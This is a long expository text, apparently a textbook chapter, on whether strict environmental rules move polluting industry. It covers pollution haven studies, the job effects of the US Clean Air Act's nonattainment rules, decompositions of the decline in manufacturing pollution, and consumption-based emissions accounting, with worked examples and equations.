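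To compare countries, many researchers use an index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The index now covers 13 policy instruments, mainly on climate and air pollution, in 40 countries from 1990 to 2020 (OECD, *How stringent are environmental policies*). Botta and Kozluk, who built the original version, call it a simplification in *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* (2014), but found that it agreed fairly well with surveys and with measures based on environmental results. It gives each country one score a year, so it can't show whether a government is stricter with refineries than with paper mills.

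### How a strict rule can seem to reduce imports

Even accurate figures on abatement spending can mislead if they combine clean and dirty producers. Levinson and Taylor call this aggregation bias.

Suppose a metals sector sells $100 million a year, half from dirty smelters and half from clean finishing shops. The smelters spend 6 percent of their sales on pollution control and the shops spend 1 percent, so the sector spends 3.5 percent. A new rule doubles the cost for every plant, to 12 and 2 percent. The smelters can't compete at 12 percent, so they close, and their customers import $50 million of metal. Only the shops remain, so the sector now spends 2 percent.

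The rule caused all the new imports, even though the sector's measured compliance cost fell from 3.5 to 2 percent while its imports rose by $50 million.

A second hypothetical sector has the same make-up and faces the same new rule, but its products are too heavy to ship far. No plant closes, so its compliance spending doubles to 7 percent, and its imports don't change. An economist who compared the two sectors would find that imports rose where compliance costs fell and stayed flat where they doubled, and could easily and wrongly conclude that strict rules keep imports out.

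The distortion can also go the other way. If the smelters have to stay near their ore and the finishing shops leave instead, the sector's spending jumps to 12 percent, even though no plant's cost more than doubled. Levinson and Taylor accept that the direction is uncertain in general, but manufacturing in the United States did shift toward cleaner goods. When they held the mix of industries at its 1974 proportions, the calculated abatement spending for later years was higher than the recorded figures, and finer industry categories made the gap larger. Finer categories can't remove the problem, because any category contains some producers that are dirtier than others.

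Changes in foreign rules have a similar effect. If Mexico tightened its rules, some American smelters that would otherwise have closed might survive. The sector's average compliance cost would rise and its imports would fall without any change in American law.

### Levinson and Taylor's remedy

Levinson and Taylor studied American trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. The 20 sectors with the lowest abatement costs spent 0.12 percent of value added on running their pollution controls, and the 20 with the highest spent 4.8 percent. Net imports from Mexico were higher in the low-cost group, though not by a statistically significant amount, while net imports from Canada were clearly higher in the high-cost group. This simple comparison makes Canada look more like a pollution haven than Mexico, but the more likely explanation is that Canada has plentiful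 natural resources, which dirty industries use, and Mexico has plentiful labour, which clean industries use.

To remove such advantages, they used panel data, which follow the same sectors over several years. Their equation was

$$N_{it} = a\,\theta_{it} + b\,T_{it} + c_i + d_t + e_{it}$$

Here $N_{it}$ is net imports in sector $i$ in year $t$ as a share of American shipments, $\theta_{it}$ is abatement spending as a share of value added, and $T_{it}$ is the tariff. The constant $c_i$ absorbs anything about a sector that doesn't change, such as its need for timber, $d_t$ absorbs anything that affects every sector in the same year, and $e_{it}$ is whatever remains. The coefficient $a$ measures how much net imports rose when abatement spending rose by 1 percentage point, which was 0.06 points for imports from Mexico and 0.53 points for imports from Canada.

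This doesn't solve the aggregation problem, because the smelters leave during the years the panel covers. Levinson and Taylor therefore added instruments, which are variables that change an industry's compliance cost but have no other connection to its trade. Suppose furniture factories share a state with oil refineries, and the refineries expand. The air gets worse, the state tightens its rules, and furniture makers pay more to comply for reasons unrelated to furniture. If furniture imports then rise, the tighter rules are probably the cause.

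For each sector, Levinson and Taylor estimated other industries' emissions of 14 pollutants in the states where that sector operated. They also used incomes in those states, because richer residents tend to want cleaner air. They weighted each state by its share of the sector in 1977, so later moves couldn't affect the result.

With instruments, the estimated effects rose to 0.14 for Mexico and 0.79 for Canada. In millions of 1982 dollars, they imply the following:

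| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| **Average sector** | | |
| Rise in net imports due to abatement costs, panel only | 6 | 53 |
| Same, with instruments | 14 | 79 |
| Growth in two-way trade | 154 | 601 |
| **The 20 sectors whose costs rose most** | | |
| Rise in net imports due to abatement costs, with instruments | 82 | 453 |
| Growth in two-way trade | 143 | 595 |

For the average sector, abatement costs account for an increase in net imports equal to about 9 percent of the growth in two-way trade with Mexico and 13 percent with Canada. Two-way trade is exports plus imports, so these are not shares of import growth. The increases equal about a quarter of the average sector's yearly imports, which were $50 million from Mexico and $336 million from Canada. The figures for the 20 sectors are much larger but less reliable, because Levinson and Taylor applied an average effect to extreme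 cases.

### What the instruments must assume

The method works only if no sector is large enough to change the rules in its own state. If a boom in chemicals led Louisiana to tighten its rules, chemical sales would be driving regulation, which is the problem the instruments were meant to avoid. Levinson and Taylor dropped cases where a sector made up more than 3 percent of a state's output, and the estimates got larger. They also left out the states bordering Mexico when they studied Mexico, and did the same for Canada, because trade may draw plants to those states.

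The instruments must also affect trade only through regulation. Rising incomes in a state might come with higher wages, which could raise imports even if regulation stayed the same. Without the income instrument, the estimate for Canada barely changed, but the one for Mexico fell by more than a quarter.

For Mexico, the instruments predicted abatement costs less strongly than the usual rule of thumb requires. For both countries, the instruments failed a standard test of whether they are consistent with one another, which suggests that some of them affect trade other than through abatement costs. Unlike in the furniture example, abatement costs tended to grow more slowly in sectors whose states had fast-growing incomes or increasing pollution from other industries. Levinson and Taylor suggest that national rules may have forced the laxer states to catch up.

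In their alternative versions of the test, the effect ranged from 0.08 to 0.30 for Mexico and from 0.57 to 1.73 for Canada. It was always positive, but its size is uncertain by a factor of three or more. Cherniwchan and Taylor similarly conclude that the literature as a whole has established the direction of the pollution haven effect but not its size.

### Studying a single rule

Researchers can avoid some of the measurement problem by studying one rule that applies in some places and not in others. Nonattainment designations in the United States and similar Canadian air standards create such natural experiments. Jevan Cherniwchan and Nouri Najjar compared Canadian plants in targeted industries and regions with other plants, before and after the standards took effect. Among the most affected plants that kept exporting, the standards cut export volumes by 32 percent. Affected plants also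 became 5 percentage points more likely to stop exporting.

These figures compare one group of plants with another, so they can overstate the national loss. Suppose a regulated plant's exports fall from 100 tons to 84, and an unregulated domestic competitor's rise from 100 to 116 because it takes over the lost orders. The gap between them is 32 tons, but the country still exports a total of 200 tons.

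### What gravity studies add

Most of these studies examine one country's trade, but gravity models let economists compare many countries at once. Besides size and distance, newer versions account for how hard it is for each country to trade with everyone else. Australia and New Zealand, for example, trade a lot with each other partly because both are far from other markets. Economists can't measure this remoteness directly, so they add a separate constant for each exporter and each importer in every sector and year, and another for each pair of countries in each sector.

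*Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?* (Karlsson, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues that recent studies finding haven effects did not use the full set of controls. Karlsson repeated the test for 31 countries from 1990 to 2006, using the OECD index, and found no effect across all sectors. In the five dirtiest sectors, when an exporter's rules became 10 percent stricter relative to the importer's, exports fell by 1.1 percent. This estimate became statistically insignificant when he included domestic sales. When he also allowed for the falling cost of trading across borders, it became significant again, at about double its original size.

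Karlsson then tested nine dirty sectors separately. The effect was robust only in iron and steel, industrial chemicals and other chemicals. He calls these industries footloose, meaning easy to move. But steel plants are costly to relocate, so orders may be shifting between existing mills instead.

The extra constants also remove some of the effect that Karlsson wanted to measure. If Sweden tightens its rules and loses steel sales equally in every market, the constant for Swedish steel exports in that year absorbs the whole loss. The estimate then captures only whether Sweden loses more sales in some markets than in others, depending on how strict the rules are in the buyer's country. A small estimate therefore doesn't prove that the total loss is small.

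Gravity models can also help economists test the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that lower trade barriers shift dirty industry to countries with lax environmental rules. In *Quantifying the "Pollution Haven"*, Duan, Ji and colleagues (2019) modelled world trade among countries that differ in productivity, capital, labour and trade costs as well as environmental rules. When they set every country's pollution tax at the world average, dirty industry grew in the countries that had been strict and shrank in the lax ones, which is the pollution haven effect. When they instead cut trade costs by 20 percent and left the taxes alone, dirty industry did not gather in the lax countries. It did so only in a simpler version of the model where countries differed only in their environmental rules. In the full model, productivity did the most to offset this shift, followed by trade costs.

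Duan and colleagues couldn't observe pollution taxes, so they inferred them from emissions per dollar of output. A country with old, wasteful plants therefore counts as lax even if its laws are strict. If the plants are wasteful because firms are badly run, the researchers' method attributes part of a productivity difference to regulation.

### Questions to ask of a claimed haven

- Did the rules change, or did trade barriers?
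- If a strict place had already lost its dirtiest plants, would the study's measure make it look lax?
- Why were the rules stricter in one place than another? If the answer is that more industry was there, or that the industry lobbied, the rules may be a result of the pattern the study is trying to explain.
- Did the researchers follow the same industries over time, or compare different ones at a single date?
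- Does the headline figure describe a total loss, or a gap between regulated plants and competitors that may have taken their orders?
- Which industries does the figure cover, and what is it a percentage of?

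## Polluting plants and the US Clean Air Act

The clearest evidence that strict rules move industry comes from inside the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, polluters face stricter rules in some counties than in others, so economists can compare similar plants that have the same currency and national government but different air rules.

Until 1970 the federal government left air pollution mostly to the states, and few of them saw strict rules as in their interest. Congress then required national air quality standards, which the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's 2015 Ozone Air Quality Standards* (2017), these standards start a process in which the EPA and the states identify areas that fail to meet them, and each state writes a plan to clean those areas up. The standards don't directly limit any plant's emissions.

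### What a new plant faces on each side of a county line

Since 1978 the EPA has classified counties separately for each pollutant. A county that fails the ozone standard but passes the one for sulphur dioxide gets stricter rules only for plants that contribute to ozone. Becker and Henderson (1997), in *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, describe what the two kinds of county require:

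| | County that fails the standard (nonattainment) | County that meets it (attainment) |
|---|---|---|
| New large plant | The cleanest equipment in existence, whatever it costs, and often a payment to an existing plant to cut its emissions | Good equipment, negotiated case by case with an eye to cost |
| New small plant | The same rules on paper, but later and weaker enforcement | No equipment rules |
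| Existing plant | Affordable retrofits, often after long delays | No equipment rules, unless the plant makes a large expansion |

The payments buy what the law calls offsets. If a new mill would release 200 tons of soot a year in a nonattainment county, its owner has to find another source in the county that will cut its soot by more than 200 tons a year.

Permits also take time to negotiate. Becker and Henderson learned from interviews with officials and plant managers in Rhode Island that negotiations for one major plant could involve almost weekly meetings for two years. Inspectors concentrated on large plants. Between 1985 and 1992 they visited about 27 percent of the country's metal container plants at least once, but only 2.4 percent of plastics plants, which are mostly small.

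### Separating the rule from everything else

Nonattainment counties tend to be more urban and richer than other counties, and to have more polluting factories. Michael Greenstone (2001), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, dealt with this by combining several comparisons. Suppose jobs change as follows over five years:

| | Polluting plants | Other plants | Difference |
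|---|---|---|---|
| Nonattainment county | −12% | −5% | −7 points |
| Attainment county | −4% | −2% | −2 points |

The other plants in the nonattainment county also lost jobs, perhaps because of a local recession, so the rule can't explain the whole 12 percent loss at the polluting plants. It can't explain all of the 7-point difference between the two groups either, because polluting plants also did worse than other plants in the attainment county, perhaps because of foreign competition. Subtracting that gap leaves an estimated effect of 5 points. The estimate is wrong if something else, such as a strike at a steel mill, hurt only the polluting plants in the nonattainment county.

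Weather helps researchers isolate the effect of regulation because it makes a county's attainment status partly a matter of luck. In the 1970s, the air blowing into the New York region often exceeded the federal ozone standard before any local factory had added to it.

### Where new plants opened

Becker and Henderson used census records from 1963 to 1992 on plants in four industries whose main air pollutants form ozone: organic chemicals, metal containers, plastic products and wood furniture. They compared each county with itself before and after its regulatory status changed, which controlled for the lasting advantages that had drawn factories there.

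Nonattainment status cut the number of new plants by 26 to 45 percent, depending on the industry. The largest fall was in organic chemicals, which had the largest plants. In most of the industries, plants owned by multi-plant companies responded about five years earlier than single-plant firms, which is consistent with inspectors starting with the biggest polluters. Becker and Henderson also collected data on makers of plastic resins, which turned out not to be major emitters of the relevant chemicals, and nonattainment had no effect on them.

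In three of the four industries, new plants in nonattainment counties were larger than new plants elsewhere, though the gap disappeared within about ten years. Becker and Henderson think companies built everything at once to avoid negotiating a second permit. Production also seems to have shifted from big companies to small firms. In metal containers, multi-plant companies opened 106 plants between 1967 and 1972 but only 45 between 1987 and 1992, while single-plant firms opened about as many as before. The evidence for this shift is weaker because it comes from a national trend, which other changes over the period could also explain.

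Rules that are strict on new plants and lenient on old ones should also keep old plants open longer. In the published version of the study, *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, Becker and Henderson conclude that large plants built before the rules did stay open longer and that this added to pollution. The working paper's evidence comes mostly from organic chemicals. Organic chemical plants that opened between 1963 and 1967 had about a 56 percent chance of surviving the next five years, compared with 94 percent for those that opened between 1967 and 1972, just before regulation began. Results for metal containers and furniture were too imprecise to show much. A later productivity study by Greenstone, List and Syverson found that nonattainment made polluting plants slightly more likely to close, so the protection for old plants was probably far from universal.

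Moving to cleaner counties was costly for firms, which gave up sites they would otherwise have preferred. The move may still have reduced the harm from pollution, since fewer people live in attainment counties and spreading emissions out can lower the worst ozone peaks. But it also made the air in those counties dirtier, contrary to the Act's intent.

### The 590,000 jobs

Greenstone's study covered more industries and four pollutants: carbon monoxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and particulates (soot and dust). He combined 1.75 million plant records from the manufacturing censuses of 1967 to 1987 with the Clean Air Act status of 3,070 counties. He counted an industry as a polluter if it produced at least 7 percent of industrial emissions of one of these pollutants, which gave him 12 polluting industries.

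In the version with the fullest controls, carbon monoxide nonattainment reduced employment at plants emitting that gas by 16.3 percent over five years, and ozone nonattainment reduced it by 4.9 percent. The effects of the other two designations were small. To turn percentages into jobs, he multiplied them by the number of people working in the affected plants. For carbon monoxide, employment in the three five-year periods after 1972 was 201,108, 302,989 and 226,294, so

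$$0.163 \times (201{,}108 + 302{,}989 + 226{,}294) \approx 119{,}100 \text{ jobs.}$$

The same calculation for ozone gives a loss of 423,400 jobs. The loss is this large because industries that emit ozone-forming chemicals employed nearly a third of all manufacturing workers. In total, polluting industries in nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output (in 1987 dollars) relative to attainment counties between 1972 and 1987.

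The estimate of jobs lost has a wide margin of error, from about 118,000 to 1,065,000. The margins for capital and output include zero, so those totals are much less certain than they look when quoted alone. The direction of the job effect is more certain than its size, since 18 of the 23 separate job estimates by industry and pollutant were negative. Old plants lost jobs as well as new ones. Plants that operated throughout a five-year period grew more slowly in nonattainment counties, so leniency toward old plants did not fully protect them. The effect appeared both in the declining industrial states around the Great Lakes and in the rest of the country.

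### How much of a relative loss is a national loss

As with the Canadian exporters, a gap between regulated and unregulated places can overstate the national loss. If 100 jobs move from a nonattainment county to its neighbour, the gap between the two grows by 200 jobs but the country loses none. If the 100 jobs disappear instead, the gap grows by only 100, all of it a national loss. The size of the gap therefore doesn't reveal the size of the national loss. If $G$ is the measured gap and $s$ is the share of departing jobs that reappear in attainment counties, then $G/(1+s)$ jobs left and the national loss is

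$$G\,\frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

For Greenstone's estimate, that gives:

| Share that reappears in attainment counties | Jobs that left nonattainment counties | National loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 590,000 | 590,000 |
| Half | 393,000 | 197,000 |
| All | 295,000 | 0 |

Greenstone warned about this double counting and said he could not tell from his data whether lost production went to attainment counties or abroad. He gave two reasons to doubt that all of it went to attainment counties. First, counties changed status often. Of the 945 counties that failed at least one standard, only 21 kept the same designations for all four pollutants throughout, so a firm that moved to a clean county couldn't count on escaping the rules for long. Second, many of the industries, such as steel and paper, have expensive plants that are hard to move. But such plants are also hard to move abroad, so the second reason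 is poor evidence that they relocated there. It fits better with plants shrinking while competitors at home or abroad took their orders.

The comparison can also understate the Act's effect. Attainment counties had rules too, and a loss that the Act caused equally in both kinds of county would not appear in the difference between them.

### How the EPA drew the map before 1978

The EPA didn't publish a list of nonattainment counties in the early 1970s, and officials told Greenstone that the records no longer existed. He used readings from pollution monitors instead, counting a county as nonattainment for 1972 to 1977 if a monitor there had recorded pollution above the standard in 1972.

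In *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked the official designations and found that before 1978 the EPA judged whole regions, groups of neighbouring counties that shared the same air, rather than individual counties. If one county exceeded the standard, every county in the same region and state was in nonattainment. For particulates, this put 2,069 counties in nonattainment in 1972, two-thirds of those in the contiguous United States. When the EPA began judging counties one by one in 1978, the number fell to 433.

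Cropper and colleagues then tested how each set of designations affected the share of a county's jobs in polluting industries. They found no reliable effect of the 1972 designations, except that counties in nonattainment for carbon monoxide lost some polluting jobs when compared only with neighbouring counties. After the 1978 designations, the share fell by about 1 percentage point in counties that failed the particulate standard, where it had averaged about 10 percent. That implies about 525,000 fewer polluting jobs, relative to attainment counties, in an average year between 1978 and 1988.

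This is close to Greenstone's total, but he added up job shortfalls from three successive periods, whereas Cropper and colleagues measured an average gap. In his results the carbon monoxide and ozone standards account for nearly all the losses, while in theirs the particulate standard accounts for most of them. So the new work supports a loss of roughly the size he found but places it after 1978, and it remains uncertain which standard caused the loss.

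It also doesn't prove that nothing happened before 1978. Many counties in the official regions had clean air, and regulators seem to have left them alone. Among continuously monitored counties, particulates fell faster after 1972 in those with readings above the standard. Greenstone's monitor readings may therefore have been a better guide than the official map to where regulators were acting. He also reported that his conclusions held without the years 1972 to 1977. Becker and Henderson, who used the official regions for the early 1970s, found an early drop in new plants only among the big chemical companies.

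The 1977 amendments introduced offsets and required the cleanest equipment at the same time as the set of counties facing strict rules changed, and Cropper and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two changes. Requiring both offsets and the cleanest equipment in two-thirds of the country's counties would have left firms few places to avoid them.

### Counties that negotiate their status

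The experiment also depends on designations being unrelated to how a county's industry would have fared anyway. If a boom raises pollution, pushes a county into nonattainment and then ends by itself, the slump could be wrongly attributed to the rule. Greenstone controlled for each plant's earlier growth and got nearly the same results.

*The Employment and Concentration Effects of the Nonattainment Standards* (Curtis 2018), a working paper, describes a bias in the other direction. States bargain with the EPA over which counties to list. After the agency tightened the ozone standard in 1997, the resulting county designations took effect only in 2004. North Carolina won a reprieve for the area around Greensboro and Winston-Salem partly by showing that its emissions were already falling. In a later round, only four counties in the Atlanta area had readings above the limit, but the EPA listed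 18 because it expected industry in the others to add to the city's ozone. Listed counties are therefore more likely to have healthy industries. A simple before-and-after comparison for 2004 makes nonattainment look good for jobs, with employment in polluting industries 12 to 14 percent higher than in unlisted counties.

Curtis dealt with this by matching. For each polluting industry in a newly listed county, he found the same industry in unlisted counties of the same part of the country, with similar size, past growth and emissions. John List and three co-authors had used matching in 2003 to study the opening of new plants. Curtis found that employment at first held up better in the listed counties, perhaps because plants hired people to install and run the new equipment. After ten years the difference was close to zero, but the listed counties had 6 percent fewer plants, and their average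 plant was 8 percent larger. He takes this as a sign that the rules made entry expensive and protected existing firms at the expense of their customers.

Curtis left out any industry with fewer than 50 workers in a county, so he would miss a new factory in a place with almost no industry. The earlier studies suggest that new factories respond strongly to regulation. By 2004, many plants also already had equipment that met the stricter rules. His result is good evidence that a later tightening led to few job losses in established industrial counties, but it doesn't overturn the findings about the period around 1980.

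### What workers lost

Most displaced workers eventually find another job, so Greenstone argued that the real cost is that of adjusting, including lower pay in the next job. Curtis cites a 2013 estimate by the economist Reed Walker that the Clean Air Act's rules cost workers $5.4 billion in such transitions. People who lose their jobs bear that cost even if every job reappears in the next county and national employment doesn't fall.

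### From counties to countries

These studies are strong evidence for the pollution haven effect. Stricter rules reduced polluting activity in the places that had them, even though compliance costs were a small part of most firms' spending. Moving within the United States is cheap enough for these small costs to matter. In the steel example, a firm choosing a site for a new mill would build in the next county to save $7.50 a ton if shipping from there cost only $2 more, but it would not go abroad for the same saving if shipping the steel home cost $25.

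Greenstone's estimate also puts a rough limit on how much industry could have moved abroad because some counties had stricter rules than others. His 590,000 jobs were 3.4 percent of manufacturing employment. Even if none of them had reappeared in attainment counties, that would be a modest loss over 15 years, though it would be about 6 percent at the top of his margin of error. The true figure is probably much lower, because new plants did shift toward attainment counties. The limit doesn't cover industry that left because of nationwide rules.

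Greenstone thought his findings implied that polluters would also tend to move production toward countries with lax rules. That is a reasonable guess about the direction, but the difference between a strict county and its neighbour is a poor guide to how much production would move. The census records cover only plants in the United States, so if a company built a factory in Mexico instead of Ohio, the records would show only that no factory opened in Ohio.

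## Whether rich countries cleaned up by importing dirty goods

American factories release far less soot and sulphur than they did in the 1970s, although they produce more. One explanation, which follows from the pollution haven hypothesis, is that the United States stopped making many of its dirty goods and imported them from poorer countries instead. If so, the pollution moved to those countries, and they couldn't clean up the same way later because they would need still poorer countries to take their own dirty industry.

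Economists have tested this explanation by combining national pollution totals with data on imports and exports.

### Scale, composition and technique

The scale, composition and technique effects from Copeland and Taylor's model can also be measured in real data. Economists write a country's industrial pollution as

$$P = V \sum_i \theta_i z_i$$

where $P$ is total pollution, $V$ is total output, $\theta_i$ is industry $i$'s share of output, and $z_i$ is its pollution per dollar of output. A change in $V$ is the scale effect, a change in the shares is the composition effect, and a change in pollution per dollar is the technique effect.

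Suppose a country makes only steel and software:

| | Year 1 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel output | $40 million | $45 million |
| Software output | $60 million | $105 million |
| Soot per $1 million of steel | 10 tons | 4 tons |
| Soot per $1 million of software | 1 ton | 1 ton |
| Total soot | 460 tons | 285 tons |

- **Scale.** Output grew by half. If nothing else had changed, soot would have risen by half too, to 690 tons.
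- **Composition.** Steel's share of output fell from 40 to 30 percent. With that mix and the old emission rates, soot would have been 555 tons, which is 135 tons lower.
- **Technique.** Steel mills also got cleaner, which cut another 270 tons and brought the total to 285.

Growth alone would have put soot 405 tons above its actual level. Technique accounts for two-thirds of that gap and composition for one-third.

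Steel output rose by $5 million to $45 million, but it would have reached $60 million if steel had kept its 40 percent share. The composition effect comes from this $15 million shortfall. Imports may have made up some of it, but buyers may also have spent more of their money on software, so the effect alone doesn't show that imports replaced domestic steel. If net steel imports rose by $5 million, trade accounts for a third of the composition effect and a ninth of the whole clean-up.

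Tastes seem to have mattered in the United States, where Levinson and James O'Brien found that households have moved toward a less polluting mix of goods.

### Why American factories got cleaner

Over about 30 years, pollution from American manufacturing fell by roughly 60 percent while real output rose by 70 percent. *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing* (Levinson 2009) found that most of the fall came from cleaner production techniques, which accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the clean-up between 1987 and 2001. The rest came from a change in the mix of goods produced. Higher net imports of dirty goods could explain at most about half of that change, and so at most about a fifth of the clean-up.

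For this method, Levinson had emission rates for only one year, so he attributed to technique whatever change in emissions scale and composition didn't explain, including any error in the rates. *A Direct Estimate of the Technique Effect* (Levinson 2014) used six national emissions inventories from 1990 to 2008, which provided rates that varied over time for more than 400 industries.

Sulphur dioxide illustrates both methods. Manufacturing output rose by 35 percent over the period while sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 65 percent, a gap of 100 points. If emission rates had stayed fixed, the changes in scale and mix would have raised emissions by 23 percent, so composition explains 12 of the 100 points and technique explains the other 88. Levinson also measured technique directly by holding the mix of industries fixed and changing only the emission rates. Sulphur dioxide per dollar of output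 then fell by 68 percent with the 1990 mix and by 71 percent with the 2008 mix, compared with an actual fall of 74 percent. By this measure, technique accounted for more than 90 percent of the clean-up for all six pollutants he studied.

Each industry makes a mix of products, though, so if steelmakers switched from dirty products to clean ones, Levinson's figures would count that as technique. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, used data on 1,440 products, including 24 from blast furnaces and steel mills. They found that almost all the fall in pollution still came from lower emissions per dollar of the same product. When a plant made several products, they had to divide its emissions in proportion to sales, so they could have missed some switching within plants.

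A mill could also stop smelting ore and roll imported slabs instead. Its pollution per dollar of steel sold would fall, and this would count as technique even though the dirtiest stage had moved abroad. But Levinson got similar results when he measured output by value added, which excludes purchased materials and would therefore fall at such a mill. This kind of offshoring probably explains little of the clean-up.

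### What made technique improve

Production techniques could have become cleaner without any new rules, through ordinary productivity growth. In 1990, American plants that were 10 percent more productive than others emitted about 10 percent less nitrogen oxide per dollar of output.

To compare the possible causes, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which firms spend money on pollution control to avoid a tax on emissions. The tax represents all the rules a plant faces, which is a large simplification, since refineries around Los Angeles once faced 11 local air rules in addition to state and federal ones. Shapiro and Walker inferred the size of the tax from what firms emitted and spent on control, then asked how emissions would have changed if only the tax, only productivity or only trade costs had changed.

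The implied tax on every regulated pollutant that Shapiro and Walker studied more than doubled between 1990 and 2008, while the implied tax on carbon dioxide, which federal law did not limit, barely changed. The rising tax explained most of the 60 percent fall in emissions, and productivity and trade explained little. Their 2015 draft attributed 75 percent or more of the fall to regulation, but the published abstract gives the share only as "most".

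Because they inferred the tax from firms' behaviour, a cause outside the model could look like tighter regulation. The carbon dioxide result makes this less likely, since a general improvement in efficiency should have cut carbon dioxide too. But that result doesn't rule out a cause such as cheaper low-sulphur coal, which would cut sulphur emissions but not carbon emissions.

This is consistent with the finding that the Clean Air Act moved plants between counties, because a plant that leaves a strict county for a lax one still counts in the national totals and doesn't change the national mix of goods.

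Studies of the European Union and Canada also found that composition played only a small role. Copeland and colleagues made the same calculation for about 40 countries from 1995 to 2009, and technique changed emissions much more than composition did in almost every one. In most rich countries, nitrogen oxides fell by 20 to 50 percent while carbon dioxide changed little. In China and India, emissions of both gases more than doubled because production grew faster than techniques improved. Copeland and colleagues had data on only 35 industries, so they would have missed some changes in composition. A more detailed study of India found that composition mattered about as much as technique.

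### What the United States buys from abroad

If the United States had started importing dirty goods instead of making them, those goods should have made up a growing share of its imports. In the working paper *Trade Liberalization and Pollution Havens*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2004) tested this by calculating how much of each of 14 pollutants American factories would have released making the imported goods. They used 1987 emission rates throughout, so the results reflect only the amount and mix of imports.

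Between 1972 and 1994 the real value of imports rose by 318 percent. Each of the 14 pollutants associated with those imports rose by less than two-thirds as much, so the mix of imports became cleaner. Imports from countries outside the OECD, which are mostly poorer, also became cleaner. Levinson (2010), in *Offshoring Pollution*, extended the comparison to 2001 and found that imports had shifted toward clean goods even more than domestic manufacturing had.

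A country's dirty imports can grow even as its overall mix of imports becomes cleaner. If a country goes from importing $10 million each of steel and clothing to importing $30 million of steel and $90 million of clothing, steel's share falls from half to a quarter, although steel imports have tripled. Some of that steel production could have moved abroad because of a rule requiring scrubbers. A cleaner mix of imports is therefore evidence against the idea that dirty industry as a whole moved abroad, but it doesn't contradict Levinson and Taylor's finding that net imports rose in industries where compliance costs rose.

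Ederington and colleagues also tested the pollution haven hypothesis more directly, by asking what lower tariffs did. The average American tariff on manufactured goods fell from over 8 percent in 1974 to under 4 percent in 1994. If strict rules had put dirty industries at a disadvantage, imports should have responded most strongly in those industries. Their equation for an industry's imports was of the form

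$$M_{it} = \beta_1 P_{it} + \beta_2 T_{it} + \beta_3 \bar{P}_i T_{it} + \dots$$

where $M_{it}$ is imports in industry $i$ and year $t$, $P_{it}$ is the industry's pollution control cost, $\bar{P}_i$ is the average of that cost over all the years, and $T_{it}$ is the tariff. The coefficient $\beta_1$ captures the pollution haven effect. If $\beta_3$ is zero, an equal cut in every tariff raises imports equally in every industry, and the mix stays the same. If $\beta_3$ is negative, the cut raises imports most where pollution control costs most, as the hypothesis predicts.

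Ederington and colleagues found no evidence that dirty industries were more sensitive to tariffs, and some sign that they were less sensitive. Tariffs fell further on dirty goods than on clean ones, but this explained only a small part of the shift in American manufacturing.

### Whether this holds for greenhouse gases

Brunel and Levinson expected greenhouse gases to follow the same pattern as soot and sulphur, because many of the same industries emit all of them, but they were partly wrong. Between 1990 and 2016, greenhouse gas emissions from American manufacturing fell by only 12 percent, compared with 83 percent for sulphur dioxide. Almost all of the fall in greenhouse gases came from lower emissions per unit of each good, and the mix of goods hardly changed.

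The table gives their figures for manufacturing and trade. The second column holds emission rates fixed, so it differs from the first only if the mix of goods changed. The third column is calculated from the other two.

| 1990 to 2016 | Change in value | Change in greenhouse gases at fixed rates | Implied change per dollar due to the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing | +27% | +26% | about 0 |
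| Exports | +126% | +79% | −21% |
| Imports | +229% | +254% | +8% |
| Imports from low-income countries | +858% | +378% | −50% |

US exports became less carbon-heavy and imports more so, the reverse of what should have happened if lax climate rules had made the country a haven for other countries' carbon-heavy industries. Industry also doesn't seem to have left the United States for poor countries, since imports from them shifted strongly toward cleaner goods.

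The domestic result depends on how Brunel and Levinson adjusted for inflation. Energy prices rose sharply over the period, so the choice of base year affects how large energy-heavy industries appear. With prices fixed in 1998 instead of 2011, manufacturing output grew by only 2 percent, while emissions would have grown by 16 percent at fixed emission rates, so the mix of industries became dirtier. But exports still became less carbon-heavy and imports more so, which doesn't fit the pattern expected of a haven. Brunel and Levinson add that other countries' climate policies may have been too weak to move much industry.

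### Counting emissions where goods are used

The import figures cited so far estimate what the United States would have emitted if it had made the goods itself. They leave out what foreign factories actually emitted, which is what critics of outsourcing usually care about.

National climate targets generally use *production-based accounting*, which assigns emissions to the country that releases them. *Consumption-based accounting* assigns them to the country that consumes the final good. To convert from the first to the second, economists subtract the emissions from making a country's exports and add those from making its imports.

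The emissions from making a good, counted along its whole supply chain, are its *embodied emissions*. A car's include those from the assembly plant, the mill that made the steel, the power station that supplied the mill, and so on. If the matrix $C$ lists how many dollars of each input go directly into a dollar of each product, $C^2$ covers the inputs to those inputs, and $C^3$ the round before that. With $z$ as the list of each industry's own emissions per dollar, embodied emissions per dollar are

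$$z\,(I + C + C^2 + \dots) = z\,(I - C)^{-1}.$$

Suppose two countries, North and South, each make $1 billion of steel a year. North's mills release 1 ton of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of steel and South's release 3 tons, so North emits 1 million tons and South emits 3 million. Each country sells $200 million of steel to the other, perhaps because their mills specialise in different grades.

North uses $800 million of its own steel, which released 800,000 tons, and $200 million of South's, which released 600,000 tons. Its consumption emissions are therefore 1.4 million tons, 400,000 more than it released at home. South's are 2.6 million, and the world total is 4 million tons under either method.

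Consumption accounts assign pollution to the country that uses the goods, so they can differ from production accounts even when trade hasn't moved any pollution. North may appear to have shifted 400,000 tons to South, but if trade stopped and each country made all its own steel, North would still release 1 million tons and South 3 million.

To measure how trade affects North's own emissions, economists compare the emissions it avoids by importing, calculated at North's own rates, with the emissions it releases to make exports. The difference is called *net offshoring*. The table shows how the two measures respond to different changes in trade:

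| Case | North's consumption emissions minus its production emissions | North's net offshoring |
|---|---|---|
| Each sells $200 million of steel | 400,000 tons | 0 |
| Each sells $400 million of steel | 800,000 tons | 0 |
| Each sells $200 million of steel, after North's mills halve their emissions | 500,000 tons | 0 |
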